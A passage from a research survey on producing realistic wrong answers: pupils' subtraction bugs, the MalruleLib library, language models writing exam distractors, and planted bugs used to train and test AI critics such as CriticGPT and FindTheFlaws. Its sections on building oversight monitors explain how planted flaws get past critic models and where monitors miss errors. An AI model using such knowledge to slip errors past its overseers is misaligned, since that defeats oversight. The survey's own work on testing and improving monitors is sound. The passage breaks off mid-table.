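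Some small changes to a procedure produce errors that no pupil is likely to make. For example, deleting the rule for ordinary borrowing but keeping the rule for borrowing from a zero creates a procedure that turns zeros into nines and never reduces any other digit. It gives 2787 for 3075 − 1298, where the correct answer is 1777. Brown and VanLehn consider this procedure absurd, since a pupil would have mastered ordinary borrowing before learning the special case. They therefore rule out deleting a general rule while keeping a special case of it. Anyone who generates errors by editing correct procedures needs a similar restriction, because changing a rule can produce errors as unrealistic as those produced by changing a number.

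Brown and VanLehn's theory generated 33 procedures, of which 21 were documented bugs. One was a correct way to subtract, one was absurd, and nobody had yet observed the other ten. In the three months after the theory's first test, six of the bugs it had predicted turned up in pupils' work. But the researchers knew of 89 subtraction bugs by then, so the theory explained less than a quarter of them. An extension roughly doubled its coverage, but Brown and VanLehn left the extension out because they had chosen its conditions to fit the data.

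Repair theory also predicted that bugs would be unstable. One bug would replace another, without any new teaching, when a pupil forgot a repair and improvised a different one at the same impasse. VanLehn later found pupils who did this, and the 1987 paper reproduces one pupil's test. The textbooks in VanLehn's sample introduced borrowing with two-column problems, in which the next column to the left is also the leftmost column. A pupil who has seen only these problems reaches an impasse on 365 − 109, not knowing which of the two columns to borrow from. Borrowing from the next column gives the correct answer, 256. Borrowing from the leftmost column gives 166, and not reducing any digit gives 266. On that one test, the pupil failed to reduce a digit on three problems, borrowed correctly on two and borrowed from the leftmost column on seven.

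In VanLehn's sample, 14 of 134 pupils switched procedures, but Orey cites a study by Young and O'Shea in which only two of 51 test papers showed a change of procedure. Pupils who do switch have a stable gap in their knowledge that produces varying wrong answers. A program that repeats one bug can reproduce a single faulty solution exactly, but it models such a pupil poorly.

### MalruleLib

*MALRULELIB* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) extends this approach to mathematics from elementary school to early high school. Its open-source library, MalruleLib, contains 101 malrules and draws on 67 research sources. One malrule is borrowing without decrementing, which the paper illustrates with 408 − 384.

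Each malrule comes with three programs: one generates suitable problems, one solves them correctly, and one applies the malrule to them. A fourth file tests the code. Both solvers write out their steps, so every problem has a correct trace and a faulty one.

The problems come from 498 templates with blanks for the numbers. Each malrule has about five templates on average. About 63% of the templates use plain mathematical notation, and the rest put the problem in a setting such as money or measurement. Chen and colleagues estimate that the library can generate more than a million different problems.

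The generator chooses numbers under constraints that guarantee the malrule applies. For borrowing, it builds the two numbers digit by digit so that the top digit is smaller than the bottom one in the intended column. Without such constraints, many problems would be like 458 − 324, which a pupil who borrows wrongly still gets right.

A faulty rule doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. One of the published examples applies the false rule |a + b| = |a| + |b| to |x − 2| when x = 10. The faulty trace gives 10 − 2 = 8, which happens to be correct. This problem wouldn't work in a multiple-choice test because the distractor and the key would be the same, but it could be very useful for testing a monitor, which would have to notice the faulty rule without help from the final answer.

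### Predicting a pupil's next mistake

Chen and colleagues used the library to test whether language models can work out a pupil's malrule from one mistake. The model receives a problem and the pupil's wrong answer, and must predict how the same pupil would answer another problem. In one example, the pupil evaluates √(x² + 25) at x = 8 and gets 13, apparently by adding 8 and 5. The second problem asks for the straight-line distance from the start after walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north. The true distance is about 8.5 blocks, but this pupil would say 11.

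That example is cross-template because the two problems come from different templates. In the same-template version, only the numbers change. Some runs also showed the model the pupil's steps. The table gives average results for nine models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solve the problem correctly | 65.7% |
| Predict the pupil's answer, same template | 56.1% |
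| Predict the pupil's answer, same template, with steps | 64.6% |
| Predict the pupil's answer, cross-template | 40.5% |
| Predict the pupil's answer, cross-template, with steps | 46.5% |
| Apply a malrule described in words | 32.3% |

The drop from 56% to 40% suggests that models often copy the surface pattern of a mistake without identifying the rule behind it. Chen and colleagues report that seeing the pupil's steps adds 3 to 15 points. On cross-template problems, eight of the nine models gained 3 to 14 points, while the smallest Qwen model lost 4.5. Steps can help because they rule out other explanations. For example, two bugs give 45 for 561 − 526, but a pupil who borrows writes 11 − 6 = 5 in the ones column, while a pupil who swaps the digits writes 6 − 1 = 5.

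Accuracy at solving the problems was surprisingly low for school mathematics and hardly depended on model size. Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.8%, and gpt-oss-120b, which is about 15 times larger, scored 65.0%. Some of the errors may be due to unclear problems or to the way answers were matched. In one word problem, the model has to calculate the speed of a vehicle that has gone 18 miles after 15 hours and 5 miles after 19 hours. If such problems are common, the gap between solving and predicting is less informative than it looks. The models were also well below frontier models in capability, so newer ones may do much better on every task.

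When the models were given a description in words of a pupil's error, they produced the answer that the malrule leads to only a third of the time. This is the lowest score in the table and the most important one for someone who wants to produce faulty solutions. Chen and colleagues suggest that training pushes models to correct a misconception instead of acting it out, and that a phrase such as "distribute" doesn't specify exactly where the faulty operation applies. Writing the error as a program avoids both problems.

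### What a monitor builder gains

The labels in MalruleLib are more certain than Eedi's hypotheses about why pupils choose a distractor. Each label records which program produced the solution, so the cause of the error is known.

The paired traces also help to locate the first mistake. For 408 − 384, both traces contain 8 − 4 = 4 and 10 − 8 = 2. They differ in the last column, where the correct trace has 3 − 3 = 0 and the faulty one has 4 − 3 = 1. Every equation in the faulty trace is true, so a monitor that checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. The mistake is using a 4 that should have become a 3, though one could reasonably place it a line earlier, where the pupil borrows ten without reducing the 4.

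A builder therefore has to decide what counts as the first false step, but can usually do so once per malrule and let a program label every solution. That takes 101 decisions, perhaps with a few extra for unusual templates, whereas PRM800K needed 800,000 human judgements. After that, generating more labelled examples takes almost no extra work.

Ordinary code generates the faulty steps, so nobody has to train or prompt a model to make mistakes. Chen and colleagues suggest training models on the traces to imitate pupils, but someone building a monitor can use the traces without doing that.

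### Coverage and realism

A million problems contain at most 101 kinds of mistake, and roughly nine in ten of the malrules concern arithmetic or algebra. A monitor trained on these problems could learn to recognise those mistakes and still miss an unfamiliar one. Two of the subtraction malrules, "smaller from larger" and "subtract smaller from larger each column", appear to be the same rule, so there may be slightly fewer than 101 kinds. The paper's tables name a source for 88 of the 101, so the evidence that pupils make the other 13 errors is harder to check.

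Extending the library to university physics or medicine would be difficult. Subtraction has a short, agreed procedure, and researchers could study thousands of tests to learn how pupils depart from it. Many mistakes in advanced subjects are failures of judgement, such as choosing an approximation that doesn't apply, and may not be expressible as rules a program can execute.

The traces are terse lines of working, whereas a language model may explain its choices, try alternatives and check the result in its chain of thought. A monitor trained on the traces might learn to associate errors with this terse style. Researchers can avoid this by using a program to insert errors into AI-written solutions, or by rewriting the traces in a model's style, although rewriting could introduce new errors or correct the intended one.

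The most important gap is the lack of evidence that AI systems make these mistakes. MalruleLib's malrules come from research on pupils, and Chen and colleagues did not report whether the models' own errors followed them. They already had most of what they needed to check this. Nine models each tried to solve 4,991 problems and got about a third wrong, producing roughly 15,000 wrong answers. The library also supplies the answer that the malrule produces for every problem, so a program could count the matches.

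Some matches would be coincidences, so researchers would have to check that the same malrule fits a model's answers to several problems, as Brown and VanLehn did with pupils. If few answers matched, the errors in MalruleLib would not be typical of these models, however common they are among children. If many matched, the library would be a realistic source of errors for small models doing school mathematics, though not necessarily for frontier models.

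## Language models as writers of wrong answers for school mathematics

MalruleLib contains 101 mistakes written as programs. The teachers who labelled the Eedi question bank described about sixteen times as many, but only in words, and most of their descriptions come with very few examples. Language models could supply more examples if they can turn a description into a believable wrong answer, or generate likely mistakes unaided. Several research groups have used Eedi's questions to test this.

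### A few common misconceptions and many rare ones

*Anticipating Errors Before Generation* counts 1,604 misconceptions among Eedi's 4,370 labelled distractors. Only 23 of them have at least 15 examples, and together they cover 565 distractors, about 13% of the total. The most common, using an operation instead of its inverse, has about 54 examples. The other 1,581 misconceptions average 2.4 examples each.

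Most misconceptions would appear only two or three times in this training data, which is probably too few for a monitor to learn the faulty rule. Testing would also be difficult, because a misconception with a single example can appear in the training set or the test set but not in both.

### What models do when they write distractors

In *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?*, Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues (2026) studied how large language models (LLMs) write distractors. They removed Eedi questions that need a picture or depend on the printed options, which left 429. They asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 for three distractors per question. The prompt was short, gave no advice on method and did not include the correct answer.

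The score was the share of Eedi's three distractors that the model also produced. When the models had to answer at once, DeepSeek scored 0.34 and GLM 0.42. When they could reason first, both scored 0.52. Reasoning also reduced the average number of correct answers that DeepSeek offered as distractors from 0.39 per question to 0.02.

To see what the reasoning contributed, the researchers defined eight strategies and had another model, GPT-4.1, mark where each occurred in 240 samples of reasoning. They checked 32 samples by hand and found the marking accurate. The table shows how often each strategy occurred in DeepSeek's longer reasoning.

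| Strategy | What the model does | Average uses per question |
|---|---|---|
| Task interpretation | Works out what the question asks for | 11.4 |
| Correct answer reference | Solves the problem or refers back to the solution | 10.3 |
| Error description | Describes a common mistake in general terms | 21.6 |
| Error simulation | Works through a faulty procedure | 6.1 |
| Outcome instantiation | States a candidate wrong answer | 37.4 |
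| Plausibility check | Judges how likely a student is to choose it | 8.6 |
| Final set curation | Selects a set of distinct wrong answers | 3.4 |
| Reconsideration | Returns to an earlier choice | 7.4 |

In one sample, the model writes two distractors for "Simplify (6 + 9m)/3". It first finds the correct answer, 2 + 3m. It then suggests that a student might divide only one term by 3, which gives 2 + 9m or 6 + 3m. Another student might add 6 and 9m to get 15m, then divide by 3 to get 5m. The model rates the first two answers as equally likely because they come from the same error, and it finally gives one distractor for each error.

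The models' process for writing distractors is close to what item-writing guides recommend. DeepSeek wrote out a full correct solution before proposing any distractors in 92.5% of samples, and GLM did so in 97.8%. In roughly three quarters of those cases, the model then introduced an error at a particular step of the solution. Only about 3% of samples relied on making a wrong answer look similar to the correct one.

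### Why a model has to solve the problem first

A misconception usually changes only one step of a solution. To produce the wrong answer 3.2 for 5(2x + 3) = 35, a model has to multiply only the first term in the bracket by 5 and then solve 10x + 3 = 35 correctly. If it makes another mistake, it gets an answer that few pupils with this misconception would reach.

A model also needs the correct answer to identify wrong ones. If it solves the equation incorrectly and gets 3.2, it will leave out 3.2, a good distractor, and may offer 2, the correct solution, as a wrong option.

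To test how much the correct solution matters, Zengaffinen and colleagues added the final answer to DeepSeek's prompt. The match with Eedi's distractors rose from 0.52 to 0.56, a relative gain of 8%. A prompt that instead set out the whole procedure, from solving the problem to choosing the final distractors, scored 0.55. This was not statistically different from 0.52, so DeepSeek apparently organised the work well enough without instructions.

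The benefit of supplying the correct answer may depend on the model. Yang and Li (2026), in *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, asked models to make five specified kinds of error on 20 harder questions from mathematics and science. Supplying the correct answer raised the success rate by seven percentage points for OpenAI's o3 and by five for GPT-5-mini, but lowered it by one for GPT-5. A model that can already solve the questions has less to gain from seeing the answers. The differences are small for a sample of only 20 questions, and the only author who judged the responses knew which condition each came from.

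### Getting from a description to the right wrong answer

Zengaffinen and colleagues also gave DeepSeek one of the teachers' error descriptions for each problem and asked it to answer like a student making that error. The answer fitted a reasonable reading of the description in 92% of cases, but it matched a distractor that Eedi listed for that error in only 62%.

Much of the gap comes from vague descriptions. Both 2 + 9m and 6 + 3m follow from "forgetting to divide both terms", so a test that accepts only one of them will count the other as a failure. Chen and colleagues suggested vague wording as one reason models scored only 32% on a similar task with MalruleLib. DeepSeek-V3.2 is also more capable than most of the models in that study. The 92% matters more than the 62% for training a monitor, because any answer that follows from the stated error is useful.

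Other kinds of error are harder to produce on request. In a pilot by Yang and Li, GPT-5 wrote an error of the wrong kind in 18 of 100 drafts, even with the correct answer supplied. It failed on half of the 20 drafts meant to show a student misunderstanding how the parts of a problem fit together. When GPT-5 replaced the human judge, it flagged only 8% of drafts as mismatched, which suggests that an automatic check would miss many wrong labels.

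In Yang and Li's main experiment, the models also failed to commit to a wrong answer in 424 of 540 attempts to write an error caused by missing knowledge. They instead wrote something like "I'm not sure", which is honest but contains no false claim for a monitor to detect.

### Training models to match errors and answers

Smaller models often fail to apply the error they are supposed to make. *LOOKALIKE* (Parikh, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that had to calculate 130% of 40 while making the mistake of finding 13% instead. It should have answered 5.2, but it answered 12.

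The LookAlike method begins with a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained on teachers' pairs of errors and distractors. The model writes several distractors for each error. Those identical to the teacher's distractor become preferred answers, and the rest become rejected ones. Direct preference optimisation then adjusts the model to make the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. Several rounds of this training made the output worse, so the researchers alternated it with ordinary training on the teachers' pairs.

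LookAlike produced the teacher's exact distractor 51.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for ordinary training alone and 45.6% for an earlier method called DiVERT. A simpler approach, which used the teachers' distractors for other errors on the same question as the rejected answers, reached 51.4%. The model's own inconsistent answers were therefore about as useful as human-written ones for this purpose, and most of the improvement came from preference training itself. The method treats every answer that differs from the teacher's as a failure, so it would penalise 6 + 3m if the teacher had written 2 + 9m.

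Parikh and colleagues also trained models on the reverse task, describing the error behind a given distractor. Two people with teaching experience rated how well the descriptions fitted 40 distractors. LookAlike's descriptions averaged 0.59 and those from ordinary training 0.40. The teachers' original descriptions averaged 0.81, so even these sometimes fitted poorly.

### Checking that the error leads back to the answer

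Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make Mistakes*, developed a method called MISTAKE that needs no human-written errors. It works as follows:

1. A model proposes three wrong answers to a question.
2. For each wrong answer, the model infers a misconception that could have caused it.
3. The model answers the question again as a student with that misconception.
4. The example passes if this answer is the same as the original wrong answer.

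The last step is a cycle-consistency check, in which the model goes from an answer to a misconception and back. In one example, the task is to find the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10. The correct answer is 27, the largest number minus the smallest. From the wrong answer 17, the model infers that the student thinks the range is the largest number. A student with this misconception would answer 17, so the example passes.

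The model infers from the wrong answer 2 only that the student doesn't subtract the smallest number from the largest. That description fits almost any wrong answer. The simulated student might subtract the last number from the first and get 12 instead of 2, in which case the example fails.

Ross and Andreas measured precision, the share of proposed distractors that matched one of Eedi's. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the filter raised precision from 22.6% to 37.1%. The gains were smaller for larger models, from 42.7% to 49.7% for GPT-4o and from 44.7% to 49.0% for GPT-4.1. Precision counts only the examples a filter keeps, so a very strict filter could score well while discarding many good distractors.

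Some bad examples can also pass. The simulated student sees the proposed answers as multiple-choice options and may pick the original one by luck. A strange misconception can pass because it is consistent. For example, a student who always added 1 to the correct range would answer 28, and 28 would lead back to the same description, but few real students are likely to do this.

The researchers also trained Llama on the examples, giving more weight to those that passed. When given a description of a misconception, Llama then chose the matching wrong answer 44.4% of the time, up from 40.8%. GPT-4.1 did so 66.3% of the time without this training, although it solved 92.4% of the questions correctly.

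### Predicting which answers students will choose

Language models are also weak at choosing among candidate distractors. Zengaffinen and colleagues examined 30 problems on which DeepSeek had scored badly and found that it had discarded about one usable distractor per problem. DeepSeek had to predict students' errors without data on their choices.

Scarlatos, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Automated Distractor Generation for Math Multiple-choice Questions with Overgenerate-and-rank*, did have such data, from about 1,400 Eedi questions for pupils aged 10 to 13, with an average of 4,000 responses per question. They trained a ranking model, again with direct preference optimisation, to prefer whichever of two distractors more pupils had chosen. On new questions it picked the more popular distractor 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and 74.3% of the time when the two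 differed in popularity by more than ten percentage points.

The researchers then had other models write ten distractors per question and kept the three that the ranking model scored highest. They measured the ordinary match with Eedi's distractors and a weighted match that takes popularity into account:

$$\text{weighted match} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{matched}} p_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of pupils who chose Eedi's distractor i. In the invented algebra question, 24 pupils from the top and bottom groups chose 3.2, 24 chose 10 and 2 chose 13.5. A model that wrote the first two distractors but not the third would have an ordinary match of 67% and a weighted match of 96%.

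| How the three distractors were chosen | GPT-4: match | GPT-4: weighted | Mistral-7B: match | Mistral-7B: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from ten | 18.3% | 19.1% | 14.2% | 15.1% |
| Model asked for only three | 31.1% | 35.0% | 28.3% | 31.8% |
| Top three of ten by predicted choice | 32.3% | 36.9% | 30.2% | 34.8% |

Ranking was far better than choosing at random but only slightly better than asking for three distractors directly. But it brought Mistral-7B, which the researchers had trained on Eedi's distractors, about level with the much larger GPT-4.

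Experienced teachers were no better than the ranking model at predicting students' choices. Two teachers ranked the human-written distractors for 20 questions. On a scale where 1 means the same order as the students' choices and 0 means no relation, the teachers scored 0.27 and the model 0.30. The teachers also compared human and machine distractors, and rated the human one more likely to attract students in 62% of pairs and the machine one in 22%. This comparison put the machine distractors at a disadvantage, because the researchers had picked questions on which none of them matched Eedi's. The teachers' ratings are also weak evidence of what attracts students, since their rankings scored only 0.27.

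### Writing the steps behind a wrong answer

A monitor needs the faulty steps as well as the answer. *EduDiag*, a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, contains 8,000 faulty chains of reasoning from mathematics, science and everyday knowledge. Each ends in a particular wrong answer and comes with an explanation of the error. A model drafted chains containing five types of error, from misreading a picture to miscalculating, and people then removed illogical or repetitive ones.

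The models under test receive a wrong answer and have to reconstruct the reasoning behind it. One geometry question asks for the area of a trapezium with parallel sides of 3/2 and 4 and a height of 5. The correct answer is 55/4, and the wrong answer to explain is 35/4. In the benchmark's reasoning chain, the student adds 3/2 and 4 and gets 7/2 instead of 11/2, then does every later step correctly. A student could get 7/2 by adding the 4 to the numerator of 3/2.

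Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, instead copied the correct solution as far as ½ × 11/2 × 5 and then wrote that this equals 35/4. Another model, InternVL3-8B, listed several reasons why a picture showed a restaurant and concluded that it showed a butcher's shop. Both chains contain an identifiable false step, but a monitor could catch it by checking the conclusion against the line before. A monitor trained on many such examples might learn to check only the end.

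*EduDiag* reports that finding the error was the main difficulty for the 28 models it tested. Ordinary training on the faulty reasoning chains helped very little. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded a model partly for reaching a known wrong answer, worked better. But a reward for the final answer doesn't measure whether the steps leading to it are believable.

### Whether models make the same mistakes as students

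How well a model imitates students shows little about the mistakes it makes when trying to answer correctly. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) compared models' mistakes with students' on 3,202 multiple-choice questions in six subjects, including 807 in mathematics. At least 50 students had answered each question. The models came from the Llama and Qwen families and had 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

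When the models saw all the options, the probabilities they gave to wrong options correlated at 0.28 to 0.37 with the shares of students who chose them. When a model answered incorrectly, it chose the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking one of the three distractors at random.

The similarity was weaker when the researchers scored the text of each answer without showing the models the other options. The correlations were then only 0.13 to 0.18, and the models chose the most common wrong answer 39% to 44% of the time. These lower figures are probably the better guide to errors in free reasoning, where a model has no options to choose from. Model size made little difference to either result, so the resemblance may come more from superficially attractive options than from shared misconceptions.

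Newer models can fail in ways that few students do. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) used an unpublished 21-question physics test, which the models could not have seen in training. They gave each question 30 times to three models current in December 2025. GPT-5.2 averaged 73%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and Gemini 3 Flash 97%, compared with 62% for 267 physics students in Italy.

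Most of the models' errors came from misreading the drawings, not from false beliefs about physics. On one question that 84% of students got right, GPT-5.2 chose the same wrong option all 30 times. On another, it was wrong in 97% of attempts because the English translation used "comoving", a word with a special meaning in relativity. When the researchers changed it to "attached", GPT-5.2 was right 80% of the time.

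Students' wrong answers were more varied than those from language models. The study design partly explains this, since asking one model 30 times is more like retesting one student than testing 30 students. GPT-5.2 also ran with reasoning off. With reasoning set to high, its accuracy on one of its worst questions rose from 7% to 90%. An error that a model often makes in one setting can therefore be rare in another.

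### Traces of misconceptions inside models

A model could also contain information about students' misconceptions without using it. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* looks for such information in the activations of six small models, meaning the numbers they compute internally as they process text. The researchers left the models unchanged and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers which of the 23 best-represented Eedi misconceptions lay behind a distractor.

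The probe was right 41% to 47% of the time on questions from topics it had not seen. Always guessing the most common misconception would score 9.6%. The probe did almost as well, at 40% to 45%, when the model was given the question without a distractor. The researchers consider this consistent with models predicting likely errors while processing a question.

A simpler possibility is that the probe detects the type of question. The prompt included the name of the topic, and a question about solving equations tends to produce different misconceptions from one about fractions. Using the question alone, the probe cannot tell apart that question's three distractors, because the activations are the same for all of them. The researchers also stress that finding information in a model does not show that the model uses it.

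### Automatic scores and real exams

Benedetto and colleagues found that researchers usually score machine-written distractors by their similarity to human-written ones, most often with BLEU and ROUGE, which come from other language tasks and count overlapping words. These comparisons rest on the doubtful assumptions that the human-written distractors are good and that no other good ones exist. Human-written distractors often attract almost no students, so a model can score well by reproducing a useless option and get no credit for writing a better one.

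Measures that don't rely on human distractors also have problems. Some give higher scores to options that resemble the correct answer, so they can favour options that are nearly correct and would mislead strong students. Others use a language model in place of students, but researchers rarely check that the model chooses answers as students do.

Only three of the papers that Benedetto and colleagues surveyed counted how often people chose each machine-written distractor, and only two compared the choices of strong and weak students. An automatic score can therefore differ from how well a distractor works in a real exam without anyone noticing. The options counted toward the 0.52 that Zengaffinen and colleagues report could include some that few students would choose and omit some that many would. Eedi has the response counts needed to check the human-written distractors, but its public data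 omits those counts.

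## Experts who plant errors for AI critics to find

Test developers pretest a distractor on the kind of people it is meant to mislead. Researchers on two AI oversight projects similarly kept some errors in written solutions only if a model failed to catch them, although neither team describes its work that way. In 2024, OpenAI paid contractors to hide bugs in code as part of training CriticGPT, a model that reviews code. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues had experts check flawed solutions in several subjects and often rewrite them.

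### How OpenAI's contractors planted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, began with programming questions from ChatGPT's training data and the Python code that ChatGPT had written in reply. A contractor then followed a procedure that the researchers call tampering:

1. Edit the code to add a subtle bug.
2. Explain the bug in writing, as if reporting it in a code review.
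3. Run a critic on the edited code three times. If it finds the bug every time, try a trickier bug.
4. Rank three model-written critiques of the code alongside the explanation from step 2.

In the paper's example, the task is to make a list of n empty lists. ChatGPT's code creates a new empty list n times. The contractor's version multiplies a list containing one empty list by n, which gives n references to the same inner list, so a change to one changes them all. People learning Python often make this mistake because they expect multiplication to copy the inner list. It would make a good distractor in a programming test, but the procedure didn't require the contractor to choose a mistake that people actually make.

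A reward model learned to predict the rankings from step 4, and CriticGPT then learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI also used for ChatGPT. Judging from the published token counts, the training data included about 7,300 edited answers.

A bug could pass step 3 even if the critic usually found it. If the critic misses a bug with probability q on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one miss in three is

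$$1-(1-q)^3$$

A bug that the critic finds 80% of the time (q = 0.2) therefore passes 49% of the time. The researchers also did not strictly enforce the rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, for critics and for themselves. They replaced the critic twice during the project, so some bugs had to get past ChatGPT and others past an early version of CriticGPT.

Editing can leave traces, and a critic might learn to detect those instead of the bugs. To check for this, the researchers trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Small models did poorly, which suggests that the edits left no obvious traces. Larger models did steadily better, but their accuracy doesn't show whether they were finding the bugs or detecting faint traces of the edits.

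### Results on planted and natural bugs

For comparison, McAleese and colleagues collected natural bugs from ChatGPT answers that a human rater had marked down for a clear fault. They report that these bugs are easier to spot, since a person has already caught each one. The planted bugs are harder to find and more severe on average, but they "are not from the natural distribution of model errors", which the researchers list as a key limitation.

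CriticGPT and ChatGPT prompted to act as a critic both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on natural bugs. On natural bugs, they also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time. OpenAI attributes part of CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT to fewer trivial complaints and fewer imaginary bugs.

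Training on planted bugs helped CriticGPT find natural ones. The production version of ChatGPT had received much more training than CriticGPT, so the researchers also made a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. CriticGPT found more of the natural bugs than this version and raised fewer false alarms.

Natural bugs that a rater has already caught are a selected sample too, because they exclude everything raters missed. Another experiment partly addressed this by running CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, since CriticGPT had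 selected the answers in the first group, but it had clearly found some natural errors that people had missed.

Critics trained only on unedited answers did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, in tests where GPT-4 replaced the human judges. Contractors often disagree about which critique is better when they don't know where the bug is, and a reward model learns little from inconsistent rankings. McAleese and colleagues suspect that this explains the worse results. If they are right, the edited answers helped because each one came with a known bug, and less realistic bugs might have helped just as much, though the project did not test this.

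### Critic training since CriticGPT

OpenAI's later code reviewers work on real projects. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe one that OpenAI trained as part of GPT-5-Codex. They say that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical use. The newer reviewer can read a whole codebase and run the code, and its developers accept some missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI.

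This kind of use produces response data on natural errors. Programmers changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written changes and 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex. These figures measure accuracy only roughly, because a programmer can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. To measure how many bugs the reviewer misses, Trębacz and colleagues used issues that people had already confirmed, so their test has the same weakness as CriticGPT's natural bugs.

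Researchers have also trained small critics on models' own mistakes. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter critic trained on another model's answers to questions about tables, each with a verified label for whether it misreported the data. The researchers trained a second version on synthetic data. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), a stronger critic comments on a coding agent's work in progress, using 12 predefined error categories, and a smaller critic learns from the comments.

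Researchers who still plant bugs often use models to do it. For *Tricky²* (2026), GPT-5 and an open OpenAI model each added bugs from a fixed list of types to existing programs. The paper concedes that models' natural errors would be more realistic but says that collecting enough of them is infeasible. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) is closer to how Cambridge English reused candidates' wrong answers. Its developers collected 10,310 pairs of similar human-written programs, one correct and one buggy, and trained a model to make the same kinds of change. The resulting bugs should resemble programmers' mistakes, though not necessarily those of AI systems.

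### Where the flaws in *FindTheFlaws* came from

Recchia and colleagues released *FindTheFlaws* in 2025 and published it in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. The flaws in its five datasets originated in different ways.

**Adversarial MedQA** contains natural errors. The researchers looked for medical exam questions that models get wrong, and clinicians annotated the models' solutions. Of the 222 solutions the researchers considered reliable, 160 were flawed.

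GPQA Diamond Plus pairs a correct solution with a flawed one for each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Experts rewrote most of the draft flawed solutions and changed the answer choices in 19 cases. Recchia and colleagues consider 191 of the pairs reliable.

Modified TheoremQA consists of model-written solutions, some of which a model altered to add an error. Reviewers kept 95 of 187 candidates, rejecting about half. Test developers see similar rejection rates. Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek, for example, discarded 38% of their pilot questions.

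**Python650** contains short programs, and its developers kept bugs that a model had missed. It also includes arguments for and against each program, written by a model and checked by experts, so a monitor can review either the program or an argument about it.

**CELS** covers American law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with a formal grammar. A model wrote four solutions to each question, and experts judged each of the 4,843 sentences in them. They considered all the law solutions reliable, but only 120 of the 192 Lojban solutions.

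The models seem to have been poor at planting errors, given how many drafts were rejected and rewritten. Human rewriting can make errors more convincing, though not necessarily more typical.

### How well models found the flaws

Recchia and colleagues tested eight models, all from May 2025 or earlier, on two tasks. The first was to judge whether each solution, or each sentence in CELS, was correct or flawed. The second was to identify the error, and a Claude model decided whether each answer matched the experts' description.

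The score for the first task is F1, which combines two proportions:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

P is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and R is the share of correct solutions that the model accepts. The table gives the best score from any model on each task. In the second row, "right verdict, wrong reason" means arguments with a correct verdict on whether a program is sound or buggy but faulty reasoning.

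| Dataset | Best verdicts (F1) | Errors identified: best model | Errors identified: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python650, all arguments | 0.970 | 76.8% | 59.6% (experts) |
| Python650, right verdict, wrong reason | not measured | 40.1% | 26.4% (experts) |
| Adversarial MedQA | 0.937 | 80.4% | 34.4% (one clinician) |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 0.799 | 69.1% | 78.5% (o3 with the correct solution) |
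| Modified TheoremQA | 0.872 | 87.4% | 90.5% (o3 with the correct solution) |
| CELS Law | 0.901 | 81.9% | 58.7% (experts) |
| CELS Lojban | 0.903 | 86.6% | 86.7% (one expert) |
| CELS Surgery | 0.936 | 81.9% | 84.6% (three clinicians) |

The F1 scores can look better than they are. Half the solutions in GPQA Diamond Plus are correct, so a monitor that accepted everything would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1, and an F1 of 0.667. The best model's 0.799 is a modest improvement on that. If it accepted as many flawed solutions as it rejected correct ones, it misjudged about one solution in five.

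Models that judged a solution correctly did not always find its flaw. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as good as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it identified fewer of the errors. Physics students who took the Force Concept Inventory similarly chose some right answers for wrong reasons. A monitor tested only on its verdicts could get credit for rejecting a flawed solution even if the problem it cited doesn't exist.

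Models did worst on the Python arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. After reading some of the failures, Recchia and colleagues suggest that errors are easier to find when they lead to a wrong conclusion. But experts agreed with the official description of the error only 26% of the time, so some of these items may have no single right answer.

Experts also disagreed elsewhere. The clinician's 34% on the medical questions is one person's score, whereas several clinicians helped establish the official answers, so a panel might have done better. In science and mathematics, the researchers had no human results and instead gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, both the correct and the flawed solution. Its description of the first error still differed from the official one for about a fifth of the science solutions and a tenth of the mathematics ones. Some of these differences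 may be mistakes by o3 or by the Claude model that compared the descriptions, but others probably reflect real uncertainty about which step is the first false one.

### What a test developer would recognise

Both projects carried out several steps of test development and left out others.

| Step in test development | CriticGPT | *FindTheFlaws* |
|---|---|---|
| Survey the errors people make | No | No, though Adversarial MedQA uses models' own errors |
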